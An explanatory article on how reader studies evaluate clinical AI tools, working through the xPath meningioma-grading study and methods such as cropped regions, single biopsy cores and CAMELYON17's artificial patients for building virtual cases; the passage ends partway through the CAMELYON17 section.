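# Virtual and reconstructed cases in reader studies of clinical AI

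## Reader studies and the limits on clinicians' time

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians, called "readers", interpret a set of medical cases under controlled conditions, usually to find out whether a new tool makes them more accurate. The term comes from radiology, where doctors read scans, but pathologists examining tissue and dentists examining X-rays can be readers too. Most reader studies of artificial intelligence compare how clinicians interpret cases alone (unassisted reading) and with the AI tool's output (assisted reading), which might be a box around a suspicious spot or a percentage. In *AI in breast imaging*, Lu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found 47 such studies in breast imaging alone.

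Real cases often take too long to review in a reader study. A clinician can perhaps spare an hour or two, and one patient's scans, tissue slides or notes may take up a good part of that. Researchers therefore sometimes use virtual cases, which they make by cutting, sampling, combining or rewriting real patient material. How much to trust the results depends partly on how reader studies work in general.

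### Scoring a reader

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 chest scans, looking for lung cancer. Forty of the patients have cancer and sixty do not. The researchers know this from the reference standard, the answer they treat as correct for each case. Here it might be a biopsy result or, for the healthy patients, two years of follow-up without a tumour. The radiologist does not know the answers, and without AI gets these results:

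| | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist calls cancer | 28 | 9 |
| Radiologist calls no cancer | 12 | 51 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here 51 out of 60, or 85%. Some weeks later the radiologist reads the same scans with the AI tool, finds 34 of the 40 cancers and raises 12 false alarms instead of nine. Sensitivity rises to 85% and specificity drops to 80%.

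Those figures do not show whether the tool helped. The radiologist may be spotting cancers that went unnoticed before, or may only have become more willing to say "cancer", which anyone can do without AI. So researchers often also ask for a score, for example from 0 to 100, for how suspicious the scan looks. They then calculate the sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If a reader only becomes more suspicious of everything, all the scores rise together and the AUC does not change.

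A clinic, though, works at one cut-off. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities, suggests that readers first make a decision a clinic would act on, such as whether to call the patient back, and then give a rating. Sensitivity and specificity should come from the decision, and the ROC curve from the rating.

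One radiologist is not enough, because readers differ in skill and cases in difficulty. In a multi-reader multi-case study, researchers analyse the results so that they apply to other readers and other cases, and not only to those in the test. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA tutorial, splits the statistical uncertainty in a difference between two AUCs into seven terms. When every reader reads every case, they boil down roughly to this:

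variance ≈ (reader part ÷ readers) + (case part ÷ cases) + (interaction part ÷ (readers × cases))

The interaction part arises because some readers find particular cases harder than their colleagues do. Under the formula, adding readers does not shrink the case part. A study with thirty readers and ten cases would therefore provide much information about those ten cases but little about other patients.

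Researchers also distinguish two kinds of validity. A study has internal validity if the difference it measures comes from the AI tool and not from, for instance, the reader remembering the scans. It has external validity if the result holds for other clinicians and patients on an ordinary working day. Improving one tends to weaken the other. For example, having clinicians read a fixed set of cases in a quiet room makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. The FDA recommends tight control especially for laboratory studies, on the grounds that the clinical environment is difficult to duplicate in a laboratory.

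### Between the algorithm and the patient

Developers usually start by running the algorithm alone on stored cases and checking its answers against the reference standard. This takes little effort, but it doesn't measure how clinicians respond to the output, and few of these tools will work alone. A clinician may ignore a good algorithm or follow a bad one. According to the FDA, performance can also depend on when the output appears and on the number, size and shape of the marks.

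The most direct test is a trial on patients in ordinary care, which the FDA calls a field test. But disease is often rare, so such a trial may need many patients. If five in every thousand people at a screening clinic have cancer, a trial must enrol 20,000 people to include a hundred cancers. Gallas gives an example from before the current wave of AI. A trial comparing digital with film mammography took 42,760 women and 85,520 readings, while a later reader study of the same two technologies used images from 716 of those women and 20,382 readings. A reader study needs fewer patients because its organisers choose the cases and can include a much higher proportion with disease than a clinic would see. The FDA calls such a study "a possible surrogate for a field test".

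Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorted the evidence on 173 commercial products into levels, with technical performance and diagnostic accuracy at the bottom, clinical decisions and patient outcomes in the middle, and socio-economic impact at the top. A reader study falls roughly between the bottom and middle levels, because it measures accuracy, but the clinician's rather than the product's.

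Regulators rely on that figure. For one class of software, which includes programs that mark possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay, US rules require the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device went wrong, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA replied that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after a misdiagnosis, and that on a screening mammogram a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a correct mark from a false one. In a reader study, by contrast, the reference standard is available from the start.

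Clinical AI devices are seldom tested in patient trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, matched every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025 against trial registries and publications. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. In radiology, Lunde found registered trials for three of 1,059 devices. The matching could have missed some trials, such as those in registries outside the search, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. When a device has been tested in a reader study, that study is often the strongest evidence available about its use by clinicians.

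### What AI reader studies look like

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 multi-reader multi-case studies from a search that ended in February 2024. The medians were 5.5 readers and 159.5 images per study. In a study by Yan and colleagues, two radiologists each read 622 MRI cases, while in one by Rockall and colleagues, 25 readers each read 10 to 16 scans from a set of 188. (The review's text gives 18 as the largest number of readers, but its table lists the 25.) On average, about half the cases in a set were cancers. Only six studies gave readers less than the full set.

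In the 23 studies with usable data, average sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and average specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall gain as not statistically significant, but this may understate the evidence for the tools. Only two of the 34 studies reported a confidence interval for the difference between the conditions, so the reviewers had to compare two separate averages and lost most of the benefit of having the same reader judge the same case with and without AI.

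Other problems could make the tools look better than they are. The reviewers had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, and serious ones in four, mostly because of the order of the readings. A reader who sees a case twice may do better the second time, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the second reading was often the assisted one. Four studies left no gap between readings and let readers revise their first answer after seeing the AI's. The FDA accepts that sequence for tools that serve as a second look, so it is not always a fault. Another four did not report any precaution. When the reviewers excluded seven studies with no gap or no information about order, the gain from AI assistance stayed about the same, with sensitivity rising from 0.61 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.81 to 0.87. The missing gaps therefore probably do not explain the whole effect, though order effects could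 still be present in the remaining studies.

Poor reporting makes this harder to sort out. Only one study in the meta-analysis stated the threshold at which its readers called a case positive. None of the studies in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of research on lung nodules in CT scans, had published results for each reader and case. A proper pooled analysis needs those results, so the review's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

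Zhao and colleagues called for guidelines on these studies, and a project to write some began in June 2026. It is listed as *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* in the COMET Initiative's public registry of core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of what every study in a field should at least measure. Rachel Kuo, a plastic surgery registrar and research fellow at Oxford, leads the project, which should run until July 2028 and needs further funding. The registry entry describes the multi-reader multi-case study as the "established interim step" before deployment and the main evidence behind many regulatory and purchasing decisions. It also argues against measuring only accuracy, because two equally accurate tools can change clinicians' behaviour in different ways, one of which may be less safe.

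The team will first collect candidate outcomes from existing studies and interviews. Six groups, including patients, clinicians, regulators and health service managers, will then rate each outcome on a nine-point scale over three rounds, with anonymous feedback between rounds. A consensus meeting will decide the final list and how to measure each outcome, and design guidance for researchers will follow. According to the COMET Initiative entry, there is currently no accessible guidance on designing studies that measure more than accuracy. Measuring more outcomes will probably also require more work from each reader.

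### Why readers' time runs out

A reader study needs readers like the clinicians who will use the tool, and their time is limited because they also see patients. Gallas calls the design in which everyone reads everything "burdensome", and reports that recruiting enough readers for the mammography study was a challenge. That study had five parts with 20 places each, and 42 people filled the 100 places. In the *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, 15 dentists each read 402 X-rays under four conditions, or 1,608 readings per dentist. That many readings may be feasible when each case is a single flat image, but it is hard to imagine when each case has hundreds of image slices or many pages of notes.

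Even a small reader study takes a lot of clinicians' time. Gallas's rule of thumb is at least 20 cases of each class per reader and at least three readers per case. With two classes, diseased and healthy, that means 40 cases per reader, or 80 readings if each reader reads every case both with and without the AI. In a one-hour session, each reading would get 45 seconds, with no time left for training or questions.

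Researchers can ease the load on each reader by using fewer cases, spreading the reading over several sittings, recruiting more readers and giving each fewer cases, or making the cases smaller.

Using fewer cases works best when a larger share of them contain disease. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore with 17 readers, used 500 cases, half of them malignant, partly to reduce the readers' workload. At five cancers per thousand women, finding those 250 cancers without selection would have taken 50,000 cases. But a smaller set increases the uncertainty that comes from sampling cases, and adding readers can't make up for that.

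Splitting a reader study into several sittings lightens each day's work but doesn't reduce the total, and some readers may not return for later sittings. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice over several days. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven British radiologists had two months to complete the first round.

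If researchers split both readers and cases into two groups and assign each group of readers one group of cases, each reader does half as many readings, as Gallas shows. But keeping the same number of readers on every case then requires recruiting twice as many, when readers were already in short supply.

None of these approaches changes the case itself, so they help little when one case takes forty minutes. At that rate, the 80 readings in Gallas's minimum would take each reader more than 53 hours. The remaining option is a virtual case, in which the researchers keep only a few of the many images or replace the full record with a single page. A virtual case may fit the time available, but it is no longer what a clinician would have received at work, and somebody has already decided which parts matter.

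## A worked example: brain tumour cases cut to fit one hour

Around 2020, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and their collaborators built xPath, an AI tool that helps pathologists grade meningiomas, the most common type of tumour to start in the brain. They wanted pathologists to try it on several tumours in about an hour, and to grade one without it for comparison. But a single real case can take an hour, so the researchers cut their cases down. In *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2023), Gu, Liang and colleagues describe how they did this and how the pathologists performed.

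xPath's AI models are several years old, so their accuracy is no guide to current tools. Most later research on grading meningiomas with AI has used brain scans taken before surgery rather than tissue slides, according to *Performance of deep learning models for automatic histopathological grading of meningiomas*, a systematic review. The study is still a useful example of how researchers make virtual cases, and of how little a few dozen readings can settle.

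### How pathologists grade a meningioma

After a surgeon removes a meningioma, a laboratory prepares thin, stained slices of the tissue on glass slides. A pathologist examines the slides and gives the tumour a World Health Organization (WHO) grade from 1 (benign) to 3 (malignant). Surgery or radiation alone may be enough for grade 1, while higher grades often need both. According to *Meningioma Grading beyond Histopathology*, 7 to 25% of grade 1 tumours come back, compared with 29 to 52% of grade 2 and 50 to 94% of grade 3 tumours.

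The grade depends heavily on the number of mitoses, or dividing cells, which the pathologist counts in ten consecutive high-power fields. A high-power field is the area visible through a microscope at 400-fold magnification, which current rules set at 0.16 square millimetres. A tumour with four to 19 mitoses is grade 2, and one with 20 or more is grade 3.

A tumour with fewer than four mitoses is still grade 2 if it has grown into the brain, if it belongs to one of two subtypes (clear cell or chordoid), or if it has at least three of these five features:

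- unusually crowded cells
- prominent nucleoli (conspicuous spots inside the cell nuclei)
- growth in patternless sheets
- areas of dead tissue
- small cells with relatively large nuclei

A tumour is also grade 3 if it looks like a carcinoma, a melanoma or a high-grade sarcoma. *CrossPath* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the project, used these rules. In 2021 the WHO added genetic criteria. As *Intracranial meningiomas* explains, a tumour with certain changes in the TERT or CDKN2A/B genes is now grade 3 even if it looks harmless on the slide.

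The mitosis count is less objective than it sounds, because the WHO rules do not specify how to choose the ten fields. Two pathologists may count in different places on the same slide, and one extra mitosis can turn a grade 1 tumour into a grade 2. *The Evolving Classification of Meningiomas* reports disagreement between observers of more than 20% on these counts. Mitoses in high-grade meningiomas are often concentrated in one small area, so a pathologist has to search widely to find it.

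Pathologists do most of this work on slides with the standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Many also consult a Ki-67 slide, on which a different stain turns multiplying cells brown. The WHO rules set no Ki-67 cut-off for grading, but a high proportion of brown cells makes a higher grade more likely.

A full case usually has more than ten slides. Gu and colleagues estimate that a resident (a doctor training in the specialty) with average experience needs about an hour to grade such a case if the findings are not borderline between two grades.

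### Cutting nine cases from 18 slides

In the first test of the tool, the CrossPath study, Gu and colleagues saved time more simply, by giving seven pathologists three cases with only one or two slides each. The pathologists graded the cases with the AI and then estimated how long they would have needed with a microscope. They took 5.6 minutes per slide with the AI and guessed 8.4 minutes without it. From that guess, Gu and colleagues reported a time saving of about a third. When the researchers later timed both conditions, with an ordinary digital viewer replacing the microscope, pathologists were slower with the AI.

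For the later study they developed a method they call the "virtual cookie cut". Pathologists at one medical centre selected 18 meningioma slides, 11 with the H&E stain and seven with Ki-67, and scanned them as whole slide images. An expert pathologist then chose square regions, each 30,000 pixels wide, from the H&E images. Two squares made up one virtual case. If a Ki-67 slide was available, the researchers cut two matching squares from the same positions. These were 15,000 pixels wide because the Ki-67 scans had half the magnification. This produced nine virtual cases, six of which included Ki-67.

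The squares are only a small part of a real case, but they still contain a lot of tissue to search. At the scanner's resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, each is 7.5 millimetres wide and holds about 350 high-power fields. A reader therefore had around 700 fields to search for the ten that mattered most.

The expert chose squares that contained the areas needed for the diagnosis. Gu and colleagues argue that participants still had to make a full diagnosis, because the cuts removed none of the grading criteria. This is a fair point, but the expert had already done part of the search. *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* warns that pathologists can easily miss a few very active spots when only one slide contains them. Readers in the xPath study could not overlook that slide, because the expert had found it for them. This probably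 made the cases easier in both conditions. It is less clear which condition this favoured, because on a full case the AI might have saved more searching but would also have produced more false alarms to check.

The researchers also removed the tissue outline. Some participants had seen the slides before, and a familiar shape might have reminded them of the diagnosis. This simple precaution probably helped, but a pathologist could still have recognised a distinctive group of cells. Gu and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they recognised any cases.

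Two of the nine cases were grade 1, five were grade 2 and two were grade 3. The researchers used three of the grade 2 cases for training, which left two test cases of each grade. In the United States, by contrast, 1.5% of meningiomas are grade 3, according to registry figures in *Meningioma Grading beyond Histopathology*.

### The session

Twelve pathologists from three US medical centres took part. Eight were residents, two were fellows (doctors in further training after residency) and two were attendings (fully qualified doctors). They had two to ten years of experience, and all had been trained to examine meningiomas. One had taken part in the interviews that shaped xPath's design.

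The sessions took place online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and participants controlled both programs through a remote desktop. The comparison program was ASAP, an open-source slide image viewer without AI. The researchers called the programs "system 1" and "system 2" to avoid biasing participants, who almost certainly noticed which one had the AI anyway.

xPath checks eight criteria, including mitoses, Ki-67 and brain invasion, and suggests a grade. An arrow points to the criterion behind the suggestion. Clicking on a criterion brings up a list of image patches as evidence, and clicking on a patch opens that spot on the slide, with boxes around the suspected mitoses. The pathologist can approve a finding, decline it or mark it as uncertain, and xPath updates the grade. The mitosis detector was far from perfect. It had an F1 score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, which combines the share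 of real mitoses it finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

Each session began with an introduction and a walkthrough of both programs using the three training cases. Each participant then graded one test case with ASAP and one to four others with xPath. The researchers counterbalanced which program came first. They timed each case from the first click to the diagnosis. After each case, participants recorded their grade and findings on a form adapted from the College of American Pathologists' standard cancer report. The session finished with ratings and an interview.

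Sessions averaged about 70 minutes, but judging by the average times per case, participants spent only about 18 of those minutes grading. The rest went on explanation, training, forms and the interview. Even with cases cut to six or seven minutes each, the researchers collected only 32 test readings from 12 people.

### What the pathologists did with and without xPath

| | ASAP (no AI) | xPath |
|---|---|---|
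| Test readings | 12 | 20 |
| Correct grade | 7 (58%) | 17 (85%) |
| Grade too low | 4 | 3 |
| Grade too high | 1 | 0 |
| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |
| Effort needed (higher means more) | 3.67 | 0.91 |
| Effect in reducing workload (higher means more) | 2.17 | 5.83 |

Gu and colleagues had expected xPath to save time, but participants took 1 minute 17 seconds longer with it than with ASAP. With ASAP, they scanned the whole image at low magnification, concentrated on one criterion and stopped when they had enough evidence for a grade. The researchers report that participants kept this routine with xPath, then clicked through the AI's evidence and compared it with the slide. The p-value for the difference was 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which treats all 32 times as independent even though four of the 20 xPath times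 came from one person.

Participants nevertheless felt that xPath took less effort. Several disliked searching for mitoses at high magnification, and xPath did much of that for them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the published average of 0.91 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers may have counted from zero or made a typing error. The other ratings and the interviews also favoured xPath, so the preference is probably real. Nine participants "totally" preferred xPath and the other three "much more" preferred it. But they were speaking to the people who had built it, and may have been a little generous.

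### Did xPath make the grades more accurate?

Gu and colleagues conclude that participants graded more accurately with xPath, but they give p-values only for the times and ratings, not for accuracy. Participants made eight errors in 32 readings, five of them in the 12 ASAP readings. If xPath made no difference and the errors fell at random, five or more would land among the ASAP readings about 10% of the time. A two-sided Fisher exact test, calculated here from the published counts, also includes results at least as unlikely in the opposite direction. It gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

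The observed gain is 27 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval, also calculated here (by Newcombe's method), runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 55, so xPath might have helped a great deal or not at all. The researchers originally hypothesised only that pathologists would be as accurate with xPath as without it. The data fit that claim better, since they make a large loss of accuracy unlikely.

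These calculations treat every reading as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One participant supplied four of the 20 xPath readings, and a pathologist who is good at grading will tend to get several cases right. All 32 readings also came from the same six cases, which may not be typical of other meningiomas.

The number of xPath cases also varied by participant. According to Gu and colleagues, some people graded more because they learned the tool faster or were better at examining the evidence. Six participants graded one xPath case each, and the other six graded 14 between them. The faster six therefore had more weight in the xPath score than in the ASAP score, where everyone counted equally. Suppose the tool had no effect, the slower six were right half the time, and the faster six were right 80% of the time. The expected scores would then be 65% with ASAP and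 71% with xPath. This difference in weighting could explain some, but not all, of the 27-point gap. Giving everyone the same number of cases, or analysing only each person's first xPath case, would have avoided the problem.

The mix of cases may also have differed between the programs. No participant graded the same case twice, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. But if an easy case came up more often with xPath than with ASAP, it would have raised the xPath score, and with only six cases, a single case could have had a large effect.

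A board of pathologists set the reference grades in the CrossPath study, but a single neuropathologist (a specialist in diseases of the nervous system) set them in the later study. Relying on one expert is a weakness when experts often disagree. *Molecular determinants of outcomes in meningiomas* reports that observers in one multicentre trial agreed on the grade of only 87.2% of meningiomas. Each test case had about five readings on average, so one wrong reference grade could have mis-scored about five of the 32. In a later UCLA study, *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies* (2024), two residents independently labelled 1,000 meningioma images before a neuropathologist made the final decision. One person still decided, but the independent labels showed where the residents disagreed.

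Even a convincing gain over ASAP would not have shown that xPath improves ordinary practice, because pathologists usually work with glass slides and a microscope. Seven of the 12 participants said they preferred this to viewing slides on a screen, and one said the microscope was much faster. They had mostly used digital slides for training or for reviewing cases from elsewhere, and usually in a different viewer. Some of the errors with ASAP may therefore have come from the screen rather than from the lack of AI. The researchers left out the microscope because they could not easily set up or observe one remotely, a reasonable choice during a pandemic. Participants were keen to use xPath in future if the FDA approved it (6.42 out of 7 on average, against 3.75 for ASAP), but the study did not test whether they would grade more accurately with it than with a microscope.

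The AI also had an advantage because its training and test images came from the same institution. Other hospitals use different scanners and staining processes, which can change how a mitosis looks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and call their conclusions "inevitably biased and speculative".

### How the boxes led readers astray

The study is more convincing on how pathologists come to rely too much on AI. In all three errors with xPath, the grade was too low, and Gu and colleagues traced each error to over-reliance. The participants had spent most of their effort on the evidence xPath displayed and missed features it had failed to detect. One of the 12 admitted, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes", and described forgetting to examine the rest of the case.

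The grading rules make this mistake easy. If xPath puts a box around the wrong kind of cell, the pathologist can reject it. One participant noticed, for example, that the AI had mistaken some neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, for mitoses. But a mitosis that the AI misses has no box, so the pathologist can find it only by searching the rest of the slide. Missing a mitosis can lower the grade but never raise it. Checking the AI's evidence therefore protects against grades that are too high but does little about grades that are too low.

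When xPath reported nothing, participants examined the slide as they would have done without AI. They also kept looking when the count was just below a grade threshold. In one case, xPath had found 19 mitoses, one short of grade 3, and the participant found five more and changed the grade. But participants tended to stop when the confirmed count was well within a grade, such as seven mitoses.

The danger is probably greatest in that middle range. Suppose a tumour has 22 mitoses in its most active area and the AI correctly marks only eight of them. The pathologist checks all eight, agrees with them and reports grade 2, which is wrong because the AI missed the other 14.

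Three errors are too few to estimate how often this happens. Participants also graded too low in four of the 12 readings without AI, so they might have made some of the same mistakes anyway. To find out, the researchers would have needed each participant's unassisted answer to the same case. Still, the researchers watched people use the tool, and the participants' comments fit the explanation.

The finding that participants kept their normal routine and added the AI's evidence to it is hard to reconcile with over-reliance. One participant described a different approach: "I just went to the areas that the system suggested". Probably some people did extra work with xPath while others took shortcuts, or the same person did both on different cases. The average time of 7 minutes 13 seconds does not show which happened.

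The session's time limit may have encouraged the shortcuts. Three participants said they would have examined more of the slide with more time. A pathologist with an hour for one case might search beyond the boxes, but one with many patients waiting might not.

Participants said they would rather reject false alarms than miss something, and Gu and colleagues recommend that such tools show low-confidence findings as well as high-confidence ones. This would reduce missed mitoses, but users would have more boxes to check in a tool that was already slower than the ordinary viewer. Another approach is to combine the judgements of several doctors. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) found that this made their reliance on AI more appropriate, but it requires more than one doctor for each case.

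## Ways of making a virtual case and what each leaves out

A test case counts as virtual if its material comes from at least one real patient and the researchers have changed what a clinician would normally see. The pairs of tissue squares in the xPath study qualify. A complete case picked for a test set is not virtual, even if the set is unusual. In the Singapore mammography study, for example, cancers made up half the set, which changes the mix of cases but not the cases themselves.

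An actor playing a patient is not a virtual case either. A clinician can question the actor, but there is no disease to find. At the other extreme, some images do not come from a patient. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* used whole breasts generated in software, including skin, fat and ligaments, with up to two artificial lesions added. The word "virtual" in a title is a poor guide, because here it refers to computer-generated images, while "virtual microscopy" means looking at scanned slides.

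The boundary between real and virtual cases is not sharp, because a chest scan without the patient's earlier scans or referral letter is, strictly speaking, a virtual case too, though only mildly altered. It is more useful to ask which parts of a case are missing, and the answer depends on how the researchers made it.

| Method | What stays real | What goes missing | What the reference standard can describe |
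|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out a region | The tissue or image inside the cut | Everything around it, and much of the search | The region, if an expert has assessed it |
| Taking one specimen from several | A complete specimen | The patient's other specimens | The specimen |
| Combining patients | Each slide or image | Any link between the parts | The result of a rule applied to the parts |
| Condensing a record | The facts the writer selected | Whatever the writer thought irrelevant | The patient's diagnosis, perhaps made with later information |
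| Inserting a lesion | The scan underneath | Other effects of a real disease | What the researchers put in, and where |

All five methods also tend to remove earlier images, the patient's history and the chance to order another test. Researchers can keep some of this if they prepare for it. In *Comparison of histopathology to gene expression profiling*, five pathologists each diagnosed ten cases, starting from one slide with the standard stain. They could then order further stains in two batches, and they recorded a diagnosis and their confidence at each stage.

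### Cutting out a region

Researchers can limit readers to selected regions without cropping an image. The FDA's eeDAP platform moves a glass slide under a microscope to regions the researchers selected, or shows the same regions on a screen. *Validation of mitotic cell quantification via microscopy and multiple whole-slide scanners* used eeDAP to show pathologists ten regions from each of four slides.

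The tissue in a region is unaltered, but the reader can't see its surroundings and does much less navigating. Navigation can be a large part of the job. Mello-Thoms (2011), in *The pathologist is not a lonely sailor on the sea*, discusses a study in which four pathologists reading six slides spent about half their time examining areas of interest and the other half navigating and zooming.

A more serious problem is that the patient's diagnosis may not be true of the part shown. Suppose a meningioma has 12 mitoses in its busiest ten fields and no other worrying features, which makes it grade 2 under the WHO rules. The rest of the slide has no more than two mitoses in any ten fields. Researchers cut a square from this area and label it with the patient's grade. A pathologist searches the square carefully, finds two mitoses and reports grade 1. That grade is correct for the tissue on the screen,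 but the researchers count it as an error.

Such errors add bias as well as noise. If eight of 20 squares from grade 2 tumours missed the active area, a perfect reader would get 12 right, or 60%, while someone who called every square grade 2 would score 100%. An AI tool that mistook other cells for mitoses might push the count above the threshold and appear to improve accuracy.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *BagShift* how easily a fragment can miss the decisive tissue. They divided slides into small patches and gave an AI model only 128 of them, or about two square millimetres. Some of the slides showed lymph nodes with micrometastases (cancer deposits between 0.2 and 2 mm across). When all 128 patches came from one randomly placed neighbourhood, they included some of the tumour only 10% of the time. Ahmed and Namira (2026) extended the experiment in *Small-lesion evidence under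 budgeted whole-slide acquisition* and found that patches scattered across the slide included some of the tumour 52.6% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a model that grades prostate cancer. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference grades, its score fell by 1.6 points with scattered patches and by 18 points with neighbouring ones. Because the reference grade was still that of the whole slide, the 18-point drop combines, in unknown proportions, real mistakes by the model and correct gradings of tissue that did not contain the worst area. Such a mismatch between the tissue shown and the reference grade was much less likely in the xPath study, where each square was about 27 times larger and an expert had chosen its position.

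A fragment therefore needs its own reference standard. Experts can grade each fragment without seeing the rest of the slide. This takes more of their time, and it is unclear what the resulting grade means for treatment, because the evidence linking grades to recurrence comes from whole tumours. Alternatively, an expert can confirm that the fragment contains the area that determined the patient's grade, in which case that grade still applies.

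When readers see only a fragment of a tumour, the patient's grade is a fair standard only if the study tests how well a small sample represents the whole tumour. In the clinic, the clinician would have had the missing tissue. A radiologist who misses a cancer too faint to show on a scan is also marked wrong if a biopsy later finds it, but the same miss would happen in the clinic, so the study is measuring a real limit of the scan.

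### Doing part of the reader's search

Keeping the worst area inside the cut, as in the xPath study, means somebody has to find that area first, which makes the reader's task easier.

In the study behind *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, for example, one pathologist picked slides showing 23 different microscopic features, and the researchers drew boxes around three regions on each slide. Every box contained at least one example of the slide's main feature. The boxes were a sensible way to check whether a scanner reproduced the features consistently, which was the study's aim, but they would make it far too easy to test whether pathologists would find the features on their own.

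Preselected regions also hide disagreement between readers. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of region as a major reason why pathologists' mitosis counts differ. If a study gives every reader the same region, their counts will probably agree better than they would in practice. The study also won't measure the benefit of a tool that helps pathologists find the right region.

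On the other hand, preselection can flatter the AI. Aubreville and colleagues ran a contest for mitosis-detection algorithms, using tumours from 122 people, dogs and cats. They took regions of two square millimetres in three ways:

- "hotspots", where a veterinary pathologist expected the most mitoses
- random regions
- "challenging" regions, which the pathologist chose because they were full of cells and artefacts that look like mitoses

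The false positive rate was about three times as high (208% higher) in the challenging regions as in the hotspots, and earlier contests in the series had used only hotspots. The challenging regions were a deliberate worst case and no clinician was involved, so this does not show how many false alarms a pathologist would accept. But readers in a study that used only hotspots would avoid much of the work of rejecting false alarms. Using all three types of region seems a good compromise where readers have the time.

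The problem remains when software chooses the regions. Ahmed and Namira tested SASHA, a method that reduces computation by examining only part of each slide in detail. On slides whose only cancer was isolated tumour cells (single cells or clusters up to about 0.2 mm), SASHA included 49.5% of the marked lesions while using 37.5% of the full computation. Another method, which processed the entire slide first, as the human expert did, and then picked the same number of patches, included 88.4%.

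SASHA's AUC for telling slides with cancer from healthy ones fell from 0.931 to 0.867 when it was given only part of each slide. For slides with only isolated tumour cells, the AUC fell from 0.753 to 0.563, not much better than guessing. Because the overall AUC gave little sign of this larger drop, researchers who cut up slides should report results for small lesions separately.

### Taking one specimen from a patient who has several

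A doctor who suspects prostate cancer usually takes many needle samples, called cores. According to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a case typically has 12 to 18 cores, and the pathologist assesses them all before giving one diagnosis for the case. The paper's test used 150 individual slides. The 2020 prostate study by Steiner and colleagues likewise used 240 biopsies from 240 patients.

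Taking one core per patient creates a mild form of virtual case. The reader still has to search a complete specimen, and the reference standard is sound as long as it describes that specimen and not the patient. Sampling this way also gives a much wider range of disease for the same amount of reading. At 12 cores per man, 240 cores could have come from only 20 men, and cores from the same man tend to resemble each other.

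Accuracy on single specimens can be a poor guide to accuracy on patients. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the AI correctly classified 38 of 41 benign slides. If errors were independent, that error rate would give a healthy man with 12 cores about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure could be quite different, because 41 slides is a small sample and errors tend to cluster in the same patient. A man with cancer in four cores, however, has four chances to be diagnosed, so missing one core may not matter much unless it was the one with the highest grade.

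A pathologist with the full case can also compare a doubtful core with the others. Without that comparison, a reader given a single core may gain more from AI assistance. This might exaggerate the tool's benefit, though none of these studies tested whether this happens.

### Combining patients: the CAMELYON17 dataset

CAMELYON17 was a contest for algorithms that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. Its organisers wanted to test staging, which summarises how far a patient's cancer has spread, so they needed patients with several nodes. They grouped slides to create what they call "artificial patients" (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*).

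They first collected 1,000 slides from five Dutch medical centres and labelled each one by its largest deposit of cancer: none, isolated tumour cells, a micrometastasis or a macrometastasis (larger than 2 mm). Only then did they divide the slides into 200 artificial patients, 100 for training and 100 for testing, with five slides each. All five came from the same centre. A simplified version of the standard staging rules then gave each artificial patient a stage:

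| Slides in the artificial patient | Stage |
|---|---|
| No cancer on any slide | pN0 |
| Only isolated tumour cells | pN0(i+) |
| Micrometastases in one to three nodes, no macrometastasis | pN1mi |
| Metastases in one to three nodes, at least one a macrometastasis | pN1 |
| Metastases in four or more nodes, at least one a macrometastasis | pN2 |

For example, three healthy slides, one with isolated tumour cells and one with a micrometastasis give a virtual patient the stage pN1mi. If a slide with a macrometastasis replaces one of the healthy slides, the stage becomes pN1.

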